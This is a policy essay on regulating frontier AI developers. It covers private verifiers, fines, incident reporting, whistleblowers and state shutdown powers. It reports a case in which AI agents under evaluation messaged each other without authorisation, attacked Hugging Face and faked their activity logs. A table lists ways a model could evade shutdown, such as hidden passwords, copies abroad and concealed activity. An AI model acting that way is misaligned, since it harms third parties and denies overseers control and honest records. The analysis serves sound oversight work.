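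In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a new kind of company called the "A-corp". Humans would own it, AI agents would run it, and a public register would list its owners. Each A-corp would have a digital key linking its agents to its assets, so that a victim could find out whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues expect an agent that needs money and computing power to avoid conduct that might make it lose them. Nobody has tested this assumption in a real A-corp.

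Argentina's government sent Congress a related bill on 29 May 2026. It would allow companies run entirely by AI agents and make those companies liable with their assets for harm the agents cause. Arbel and colleagues object that without a register, digital keys and disclosure of owners, victims may be unable to tell which company's agents harmed them.

A register would solve that problem, but an A-corp worth $32, like Life Sciences Products, still could not pay for a hospital's ruined computers. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to check that an A-corp is solvent before dealing with it, but a stranger whose network it attacks has no chance to check. A law creating A-corps would therefore need to require them to hold enough assets or insurance to cover likely harm, or make their human owners pay whatever the A-corps cannot.

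## Should governments inspect developers themselves or license private verifiers?

A duty to test a model or protect its weights achieves little unless somebody outside the company can check compliance. A government can send its own inspectors, leave each developer to hire an auditor, or license private organisations to inspect developers.

### Three ways to check a developer

Suppose a legislature wants to be sure that a new model from Larch, the invented developer, will not help an amateur make a biological weapon. Under government inspection, an agency decides how much help is too much. Its taxpayer-funded staff use legal powers to examine the model, and legislators can question the agency's head if the staff miss a danger.

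If Larch hires an auditor instead, Larch chooses the firm, pays its fee and negotiates what the auditor may examine. An auditor that misses a danger may lose some of its reputation, but it may also attract developers who want an equally lenient examination.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes putting a licensed private regulator between the government and the company. The government sets only the required outcome. For example, *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) suggests that a model should not raise the risk of a terrorist group making a bioweapon above the risk from existing tools without AI. Several private regulators then compete to turn this outcome into tests and requirements. Larch must sign up with one and pay for its services, but can switch to another. Clark and Hadfield both had ties to OpenAI when they proposed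 the scheme, and Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

| | Government inspectors | Auditor hired by the company | Licensed private regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The legislature or an agency | Mostly the company | The government sets outcomes; the regulator writes the detailed requirements |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The company | The company, at a competitive price |
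| Who sees the model | Officials with legal powers | The auditor, as far as its contract allows | The private regulator, which reports to the government |
| Who answers for a missed danger | The agency, to politicians | The auditor, if customers notice and care | The private regulator, which can lose its licence |

### What an outsider can see

A government can learn most of what it needs to know about a car by buying one and crashing it, but a tester who pays to use a frontier model sees only its answers. Hadfield points out that the tester can find out whether a chatbot ever encourages self-harm, but not how often users ask the questions that trigger it or whether the company changed the model after the test.

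A law could give inspectors access to this information, but they would also need the expertise to interpret it. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Clark and Hadfield use this comparison to argue that only a market can attract enough money and engineers to regulation. They hope safety staff will leave AI companies to found private regulators.

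Government inspectors can also face political pressure. Officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A White House that wants AI companies to police themselves might not welcome a warning about a leading model.

### What private providers cut

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) argues that whether a government should provide a service itself or pay a contractor depends on what the contract can't specify. A contractor can make any change that the contract doesn't forbid, and it keeps the savings. A public manager needs approval for changes and gains little from them. Contractors therefore work harder to cut costs and to improve the service, but they cut costs too far because they ignore the damage to quality.

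Suppose a testing contract lists the questions testers must ask a model but can't specify how hard they should look for dangers not on the list. Replacing experienced biologists with recent graduates would save $2 million a year, but the testers would miss dangers, at a cost to the public of $5 million. Developing a better test would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million.

A private laboratory replaces the biologists because it keeps the $2 million saved. It also develops the better test, because it can bargain with the government for half of the test's value, or $1.5 million. A public manager would need the government's permission to replace the biologists, and the government would refuse. The manager also wouldn't develop the test, because they might receive only a quarter of its value, or $750,000, which is less than the $1 million it costs to develop. Society loses a net $3 million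 from the private laboratory's staff cut and gains a net $2 million from its test, so the public laboratory is $1 million better overall. If the staff cut did $3 million of damage instead of $5 million, the private laboratory would be $1 million better.

Hart and colleagues thought the case for contracting out was strong for rubbish collection and weapons production, and weak for the police and armed forces. They also leaned against private prisons, which saved money largely by paying guards less. A contract can set the number of guards, but it can't easily specify how well they must handle a violent prisoner.

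A contract can specify most of the work of rerunning a published safety test or checking that two employees approved each copy of a model's weights. It can't specify an open-ended search for unknown dangers, which is a reason for governments to employ some expert inspectors themselves. However, the methods for such searches are immature, and the theory favours private providers where improvements matter most. A nonprofit may be a reasonable compromise, because its managers can't keep the money they save by cutting quality.

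The theory assumes that the government is the customer, but in a regulatory market the customer is the developer, which may be pleased if its private regulator spends less on looking for problems.

### When the company under examination pays

Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds, show how badly private verification can fail. Clark and Hadfield recount that American agencies first sold their ratings to investors, then in the 1970s began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Financial rules required many buyers to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed high ratings. The agencies rated Enron highly until its bankruptcy in 2001, and they gave top ratings to mortgage securities that became nearly worthless in 2008. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors.

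Hadfield replies that a licensed regulator has more to lose than a public official, because it would lose its whole market if the government revoked its licence. But it faces that risk only if the government is willing to revoke the licence. In credit rating, two firms dominated the market and many rules depended on their ratings, so regulators could hardly threaten to do without them.

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the others:

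- the experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, which suggests that they already knew how to measure pollution properly. Factories audited under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories made the largest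 cuts.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so its results don't show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. Still, the reasoning behind the changes applies to AI. If three verifiers each had two frontier developers as clients, and developers chose their verifiers, a verifier that lost a client over a harsh report would lose half its income. Having the state assign and pay the verifiers would remove that risk.

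Repeated measurements would work less well for AI. A second team could catch a false result by rerunning a test on a saved copy of the model, but it could miss the same danger as the first team if both used the same test. An auditor could also please a client without lying, by asking easy questions or describing a worrying result in mild language.

### Who checks the verifiers?

Private verification saves a government work only if there are far fewer verifiers than companies. Five countries, including the United States and Japan, let medical device makers satisfy the quality rules of all five with one private audit. Clark and Hadfield report that by August 2018 the scheme had 14 auditing organisations and 2,711 participating manufacturers. Officials watch some of the auditors at work. This shows that a market for audits can grow quickly under public supervision, but Clark and Hadfield thought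 it was too early to say whether the scheme worked well.

Frontier AI has about six leading developers, and a competitive market for verification would need at least three or four verifiers. A government capable of supervising four verifiers could probably inspect six developers itself, so licensing verifiers would save it almost no work. Clark and Hadfield accept that two or three companies could not support a competitive market. Their scheme seems better suited to the thousands of banks and hospitals that use AI. For frontier developers, the case for private verifiers rests on their ability to attract better engineers than a government can.

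The nearest American precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), has no competitors. It is a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers, subject to a federal agency's approval, and can expel those who break them. Hadfield acknowledges the criticism that FINRA has come to resemble a government department.

The government must also be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one. It can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars overseen by different regulators, but there have been no AI-assisted epidemics to compare. It could instead give verifiers test models with hidden faults. If it planted ten faults and required verifiers to find at least seven, a verifier that usually finds 90% of faults would pass about 99% of the time, while one that finds half would pass about 17%. This would expose most careless verifiers, but a real danger might be unlike any fault the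 officials planted.

### What California and Illinois have done

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may check compliance with California's AI laws. They can't audit their own earlier work or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that demonstrate expertise in AI risks.

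Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. They must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, instead of SB 813's original deadline of January 2028. Neither law requires developers to be audited, as Mondaq notes, but Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large frontier developers.

California's independence rules exclude auditors with some obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of the research institute METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters.

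To address this problem, the November report on stronger rules recommends that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. Large developers would have to accept continuing checks, and UA.News reports that verifiers would give the state their unredacted findings. The report also suggests considering whether officials should assign evaluations to auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment. The resemblance is partly deliberate, since Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on the report.

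Another recommendation would place a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for California's public computing cluster. This makes sense only if audits become compulsory, because a surcharge on voluntary audits would discourage developers from buying them. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office.

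### Evaluators inside the company

An annual audit can miss what happens between visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. California's advisers then considered making such arrangements compulsory, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The November report recommended continuing outside oversight, but that still needs legislation.

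METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion shows how much outsiders can depend on a company even when it cooperates. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. METR had also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An embedded evaluator on similar terms would see more of the company but might not be able to report on what mattered most.

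American aviation offers a warning about letting companies manage the people who check their work for a regulator. Before 2004, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appointed engineers at aircraft manufacturers. The manufacturers paid them, but they reported directly to the FAA. The FAA then let manufacturers choose and manage these engineers. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, journalists reported that Boeing managers had discouraged employees from raising safety problems with the aircraft's software. Clark and Hadfield also cite a government inquiry which found that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people, had reviewed the work of only nine in a year.

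Even under direct reporting, manufacturers sometimes kept engineers with poor records despite the FAA's objections. An evaluator at Larch should therefore report to the state, which should decide who gets the job and who loses it. Regular rotation would also reduce the risk of capture.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Developers may accept outside checks more readily if the checks help them in court. Under SB 813, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, so a developer can cite it but still lose. An earlier version would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

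Ball's 2025 proposal for private certification would protect developers further. A government would license several private bodies, each with its own standards. Developers could volunteer for certification, and those that met the standards would be immune from tort claims (civil lawsuits over injury or loss) when their customers misused a model. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813.

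A developer would lose the protection by acting recklessly or deceitfully, and every developer certified by a private body would lose it if the government revoked that body's licence. The protection also doesn't cover harm from a developer's own use of its models, so OpenAI could still have faced claims over the Hugging Face intrusion.

Ball compares a developer to a telephone company, which doesn't have to compensate people its customers defraud by phone. Certification would also give developers a clearer standard than the courts do, and give outsiders a way to check whether developers meet it, without creating a new regulator that industries could lobby.

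But immunity, like any complete defence based on compliance, leaves a certified developer with little financial reason to do more than its certifier requires. The certifier would therefore have to identify every worthwhile precaution itself, and nobody yet knows enough to do that for frontier AI.

A voluntary scheme may also miss the developers that most need checking. Suppose that customers' misuse of Larch's model leads to $50 million a year in expected damages, and that certification costs $15 million. Larch would willingly pay for certification. A start-up with an equally dangerous model but only $5 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it wouldn't. Clark and Hadfield's scheme would require both companies to buy regulation, although the start-up might then be unable to afford to operate.

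Competition between certifiers could lower standards, as it did among credit rating agencies. Developers have a reason to avoid a certifier that might lose its licence. But revoking a licence would expose all of that certifier's customers to lawsuits at once, including careful ones, so a government might hesitate to do it.

Immunity also means injured third parties can sue only the person who misused the model, who often can't be found or has no money. Ball's scheme could reduce this problem by capping the protection, for example at $500 million of damage, but victims of smaller attacks would still get nothing from the developer. The presumption in the earlier version of SB 813 seems better. A certified developer would start with an advantage in court, but a hospital could still win if it found internal warnings like those OpenAI's staff received before the Hugging Face attack.

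## How should violations be found and punished?

A verifier can report violations but cannot punish them. Whether a developer complies depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught and how severe the consequences would be.

### Becker's rule

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the penalty they expect. Suppose that breaking a rule gains a company *g* and does *h* of harm to other people. If the company pays a fine *f* with probability *p*, it breaks the rule whenever

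*g > p × f*

Society is worse off whenever *h* is larger than *g*. The company's choice will therefore match society's interest if the expected fine equals the harm, so that *p × f = h*, or

*f = h / p*

If a regulator punishes one violation in ten, the fine has to be ten times the harm. In the earlier example, a $300 million safety measure halved a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Skipping the measure causes $500 million of expected harm a year, so a regulator with a 10% chance of punishing the developer should set the fine at $5 billion.

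Becker pointed out that a government can save money by raising fines and hiring fewer inspectors. A 1% chance of a $50 billion fine and a 10% chance of a $5 billion fine both cost a company $500 million on average. But this works only if the company can pay. If a developer has $20 billion in assets, fines above that amount have no further effect, so the regulator must punish at least one violation in 40 to keep the average at $500 million. A start-up with $50 million could not pay that much even if the regulator caught every violation.

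The rule also needs a figure for the harm. If the chance of disaster were half or double the estimate, the right fine would be $2.5 billion or $10 billion. A regulator can more easily work out what the developer saved, using the developer's own budgets. Skipping the measure left the developer $250 million better off, so at a 10% chance of punishment any fine above $2.5 billion would make it comply. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a computer model to estimate what polluters save by not complying. Fines based on savings ignore harm, so they make sense only if lawmakers were right to require the measure.

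Delay also weakens fines, since investigations and appeals can take years. A company that discounts future costs by 15% a year treats a $5 billion fine five years away as about $2.5 billion today, so the fine would have to double to deter as much as an immediate one. A developer that expects to win or lose the AI race within two years may give the fine almost no weight.

### What the largest fines amount to

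For a developer with $47 billion in yearly revenue, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation equals about 11 minutes of revenue. The European Union can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For the same developer, 3% is $1.41 billion. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance of punishment.

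| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $100,000, then $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $141 million |
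| EU AI Act, banned uses | Mostly national authorities | 7% of revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher | $329 million |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Depends on how a court counts violations |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | FTC | Usually nothing for a first offence; about $53,000 per violation of an earlier order | Depends on how a court counts violations |

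Even the 3% ceiling would not make the developer buy the $300 million safety measure, because the expected fine is $141 million and the developer saves $250 million by skipping it. The Commission would need an 18% chance of imposing the full fine to cancel that saving. Under SB 53, a court would have to find 250 violations for its fines to do the same, even if punishment were certain. SB 53's penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without facing a fine under that clause.

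Regulators rarely use their full powers. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the European Commission fined Google €890 million in July under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The fine was well under 1% of the revenue of Google's parent company.

A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million. That is far less than the EU's ceiling, but a daily penalty gives a company a reason to stop, whereas a company that has already incurred a fixed maximum penalty saves nothing by complying late.

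### Escalating from persuasion to licence loss

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should begin gently and become harsher only if a company keeps breaking the rules. Their enforcement pyramid starts with persuasion and rises through warnings, civil fines, criminal penalties and licence suspension to permanent loss of the licence. Most companies respond to advice, and punishing an honest mistake may teach a company to hide the next one.

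Milder enforcement steps work because the regulator can move to harsher ones. A regulator whose only power is to close a company will seldom use it, because closure is too severe for most offences, and the company knows this. A regulator that can only impose small fines can use them often, but they are too weak to deter serious offences.

Escalating enforcement, which starts with mild responses and becomes harsher if a company doesn't cooperate, suits frontier AI in one respect, because there are few developers and a regulator deals with each of them repeatedly, so it can take their past cooperation into account. But a cynical company can commit at least one violation with almost no penalty, which is unacceptable if that violation could cause an epidemic. The regulator should therefore base its first response on how dangerous the violation is, then adjust it according to the company's conduct.

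| Step | California now | European Union now |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for information | The attorney general can investigate | The Commission can send formal requests |
| Require changes | Only through a court | The Commission can demand them |
| Fine | Only through a court, up to $1 million per violation | The Commission can fine up to 3% of revenue |
| Stop the model | No emergency power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

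Neither government licenses frontier developers, so neither can revoke a licence. A proposed Californian ballot measure would come closer to a licensing system. A commission would certify frontier companies annually and could modify or revoke their certifications, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. The commission could also delay some expansions of a company's AI capabilities.

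### Europe's first requests

The European Union has started at the bottom of its enforcement pyramid, with requests for information. The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

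Mondaq describes two sets of information requests from the AI Office. The first covered safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

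Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing the replies on 11 October and that the recipients included Chinese companies. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Companies also have longer to comply for models they released before August 2025.

The copyright requests should be easier to enforce, because the AI Office only has to check whether a company has published a summary, whereas it has to judge whether a safety plan is good enough. etailment reports that the Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, which would let it compare companies' answers with how their models behave.

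### Evidence on inspections and fines

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) provides unusually good evidence that inspections work. Regulators normally inspect the workplaces that worry them most, so simply comparing these with other workplaces can make the inspected ones look worse. But California's workplace safety agency chose some inspections in dangerous industries at random, which let Levine and colleagues compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

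An inspector who sees an unguarded saw knows what is wrong and how to fix it. An inspector could check a developer's copies of its model weights in much the same way, but nobody yet has an equally reliable checklist for an agent that might deceive its developer. The result therefore supports inspecting for known precautions more than it supports expecting inspectors to make AI safe in general.

Fines can also deter violations by companies that were not fined. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, and other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Warnings and other penalties without a fine had no detectable effect.

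That last finding seems to weaken the case for the lower steps of the pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite could reply that persuasion works only if companies expect something worse to follow, and companies have no reason to expect that from a state that never fines anyone. Even a patient regulator therefore needs to impose a fine occasionally.

There are so few frontier developers that all of them would notice the first fine. Suppose it raised their estimate of the chance of punishment from 2% to 10%. For the company with $47 billion in revenue, the expected cost of breaking the EU's rules would rise from $28 million to $141 million, but under SB 53 it would rise only from $20,000 to $100,000. A reputation for toughness makes punishment seem more likely, but that achieves little if the maximum fine is tiny. The mills also had to report their own discharges regularly, so their regulators already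 knew about most violations, whereas AI regulators do not.

### Why the Hugging Face intrusion went unreported

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how a government can persuade offenders to report themselves. An offender who faces a 10% chance of a $10 million fine has an expected fine of $1 million. If the government charges $900,000 to those who confess, offenders have a reason to come forward, deterrence barely weakens, and the government saves the cost of an investigation.

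A developer also loses customers when an incident becomes public. If disclosure would cost $50 million in business and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming to light, the penalty for hiding it must exceed $450 million to deter concealment, because a developer that is caught also loses the business. The EU could impose a fine that large on a company with $47 billion in revenue, while SB 53's $1 million penalty would make little difference.

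SB 53 did not require a report of the Hugging Face intrusion in any case, according to state officials. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophe;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to produce such deception.

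Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that counts as a catastrophe. Deception is the closest fit, because METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, measured hacking and was not designed to produce deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests did not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

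California's emergency services office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That describes the law fairly, but the law left the state dependent on what OpenAI chose to publish. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law.

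### The proposed 48-hour rule

The November report on stronger rules would cut the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep the 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Wiblin adds that developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

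The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline, since no deadline applies to an incident that falls outside the law, but the deadline could matter too. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert about the agents' message board on 27 June, and the agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July. If the deadline had run from the alert, a 15-day rule would have required a report by 12 July and a 48-hour rule by 29 June. The 48-hour rule would have given the state about two weeks before the attack to ask why the test was still running. This assumes that the law treats unauthorised communication between agents as a loss of control, which its drafters would have to make clear.

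A company cannot finish an investigation in two days, so its first report should contain only what it knows by then, with a full account later. Broader reporting will also produce many minor reports. According to Ziosi and colleagues, one choice California faces is how to sort incident information. An office that cannot sort reports quickly will gain little from receiving them sooner.

An updated version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress would add civil penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Fining companies for the near misses themselves would discourage them from looking for problems, but fining them for concealing near misses would not.

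### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a violation that their company never reports. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who disclose certain dangers, but late amendments narrowed the group that qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law's protection against retaliation mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed the agents' message board while repairing a server might not qualify. The November report would extend the protections to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

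Protection against dismissal may not be enough, because a whistleblower may also struggle to find another job in an industry with so few leading companies. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where such rewards are often available because the government pays many of the bills, and 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too.

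The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. A 30% reward for exposing one violation of SB 53 could not exceed $300,000, which a researcher with millions of dollars in company shares might reasonably decline. Rewards of this kind would require much larger fines.

### Can a state switch off a model?

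Fines come too late if a model is about to cause a disaster. The November report would let Californian officials order a developer to halt a model immediately. UA.News reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious danger of people losing control of the model. They would have to use the least restrictive measures that removed the threat and rescind the order once the danger passed. The emergency services office would then investigate. CalMatters says the power is for cases where the company refuses to act.

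A week without revenue would cost the company with $47 billion in annual revenue about $900 million. Counting only that loss, a week's shutdown would be worthwhile to avoid even a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. "Compelling evidence" suggests a far higher probability. There are good reasons to be cautious about shutdowns, because customers would lose money too, and officials who acted on 0.1% risks would nearly always be wrong and might soon lose the power to order them. A legislature could let the evidence required depend on the measure, so that officials could cut one agent's internet access on moderate evidence but withdraw a whole model only on strong evidence.

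Bureau of AI objects that the proposal doesn't specify what evidence would establish an emergency. The law could name some events that are always sufficient, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server. The list shouldn't be exhaustive, because the next dangerous model might not trigger any of the events on it.

The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Wiblin, who supports the plan, expects companies to argue that it denies them due process, restricts free speech and reaches beyond California's borders. The due process argument looks weakest. The Supreme Court upheld a federal law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining at once in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), because mine owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. The Court also rejected a challenge to a Californian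 law that affected pig farmers in other states in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). Whether an AI model's output counts as speech is much less settled.

A lawful order might still fail in practice. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, set out six increasingly drastic ways to stop a model and how each could fail:

| Step | Who acts | What could go wrong |
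|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or deployer | The model hides its activity |
| Cut network access and cancel passwords | Developer or cloud provider | The model has passwords that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other companies' computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time |
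| Make internet companies disconnect it | Network companies | One missed connection keeps it online |
| Cut the electricity | Utility or government | Backup generators start, or copies run abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could currently cut power to data centres both quickly and lawfully. In two recent cases, data centres kept running on backup power after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues also argue that current proposals specify who may order a shutdown but not how to carry it out.

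California's plan partly answers this objection because it would also require developers to prepare and test their own shutdown procedures. According to Wiblin, outside evaluators would check whether a model could resist shutdown, copy its weights elsewhere or compromise the controls. Such a procedure would have been useful at OpenAI, which was itself running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not stop copies that other people run.

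The federal government has already intervened once, directing a halt in June 2026 to foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Hendrix 2026, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A published test and a right of appeal would make such decisions easier to predict and challenge.

California will have to wait for powers of its own. Four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the November report, and Governor Newsom plans an order that would let agencies prepare for them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). The new legislature meets briefly on 7 December and then breaks until 4 January, so a legislative expert quoted in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) doubts that it will act before it returns.

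### Washington and the states

The FTC's inquiry into leading developers could produce the first federal enforcement action over AI safety. The inquiry rests on the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so the agency can act without a new statute if a developer misdescribed its safeguards. If a developer described weak safeguards honestly, the agency can punish it only by showing that the safeguards were unfair to consumers.

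The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also stopped it from using one of its main legal powers to recover consumers' money. Its strength lies in its orders, which companies often accept in a settlement and which typically last 20 years. Facebook agreed to such an order on privacy in 2012, and in 2019 it paid a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of the previous year's revenue, for violating it. An FTC order requiring a developer to test its safeguards could therefore matter a great deal, but mostly from the second violation onwards.

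State attorneys general have been more active, as the suits against OpenAI show. Having several enforcers makes it more likely that one will act. If three states each had an independent 10% chance of punishing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 27%. But the states mostly rely on the same company disclosures, so if one misses a violation, the others probably will too. The combined fines would also be small, since three states that each imposed SB 53's maximum would collect only $3 million.

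Shutdowns are a harder problem because an order from California would also cut off hospitals in Ohio, whose patients cannot vote in California. A federal official could weigh losses across the whole country and draw on intelligence agencies, which states lack. In November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would give the federal government emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI reports that Jacobs described it as a minimum that states could exceed. The bill would need to say what happens if a state orders a shutdown that federal officials oppose.

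Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California's rules soon, and a state emergency power seems better than none while there is no federal one. The states and the federal government could share reporting more easily than emergency powers. Congress could let a developer send one incident report to a joint office, which would pass it to the federal government and the states at the same time. A developer would then have a single deadline to meet during an emergency, and no state would have to learn about an attack from the news.
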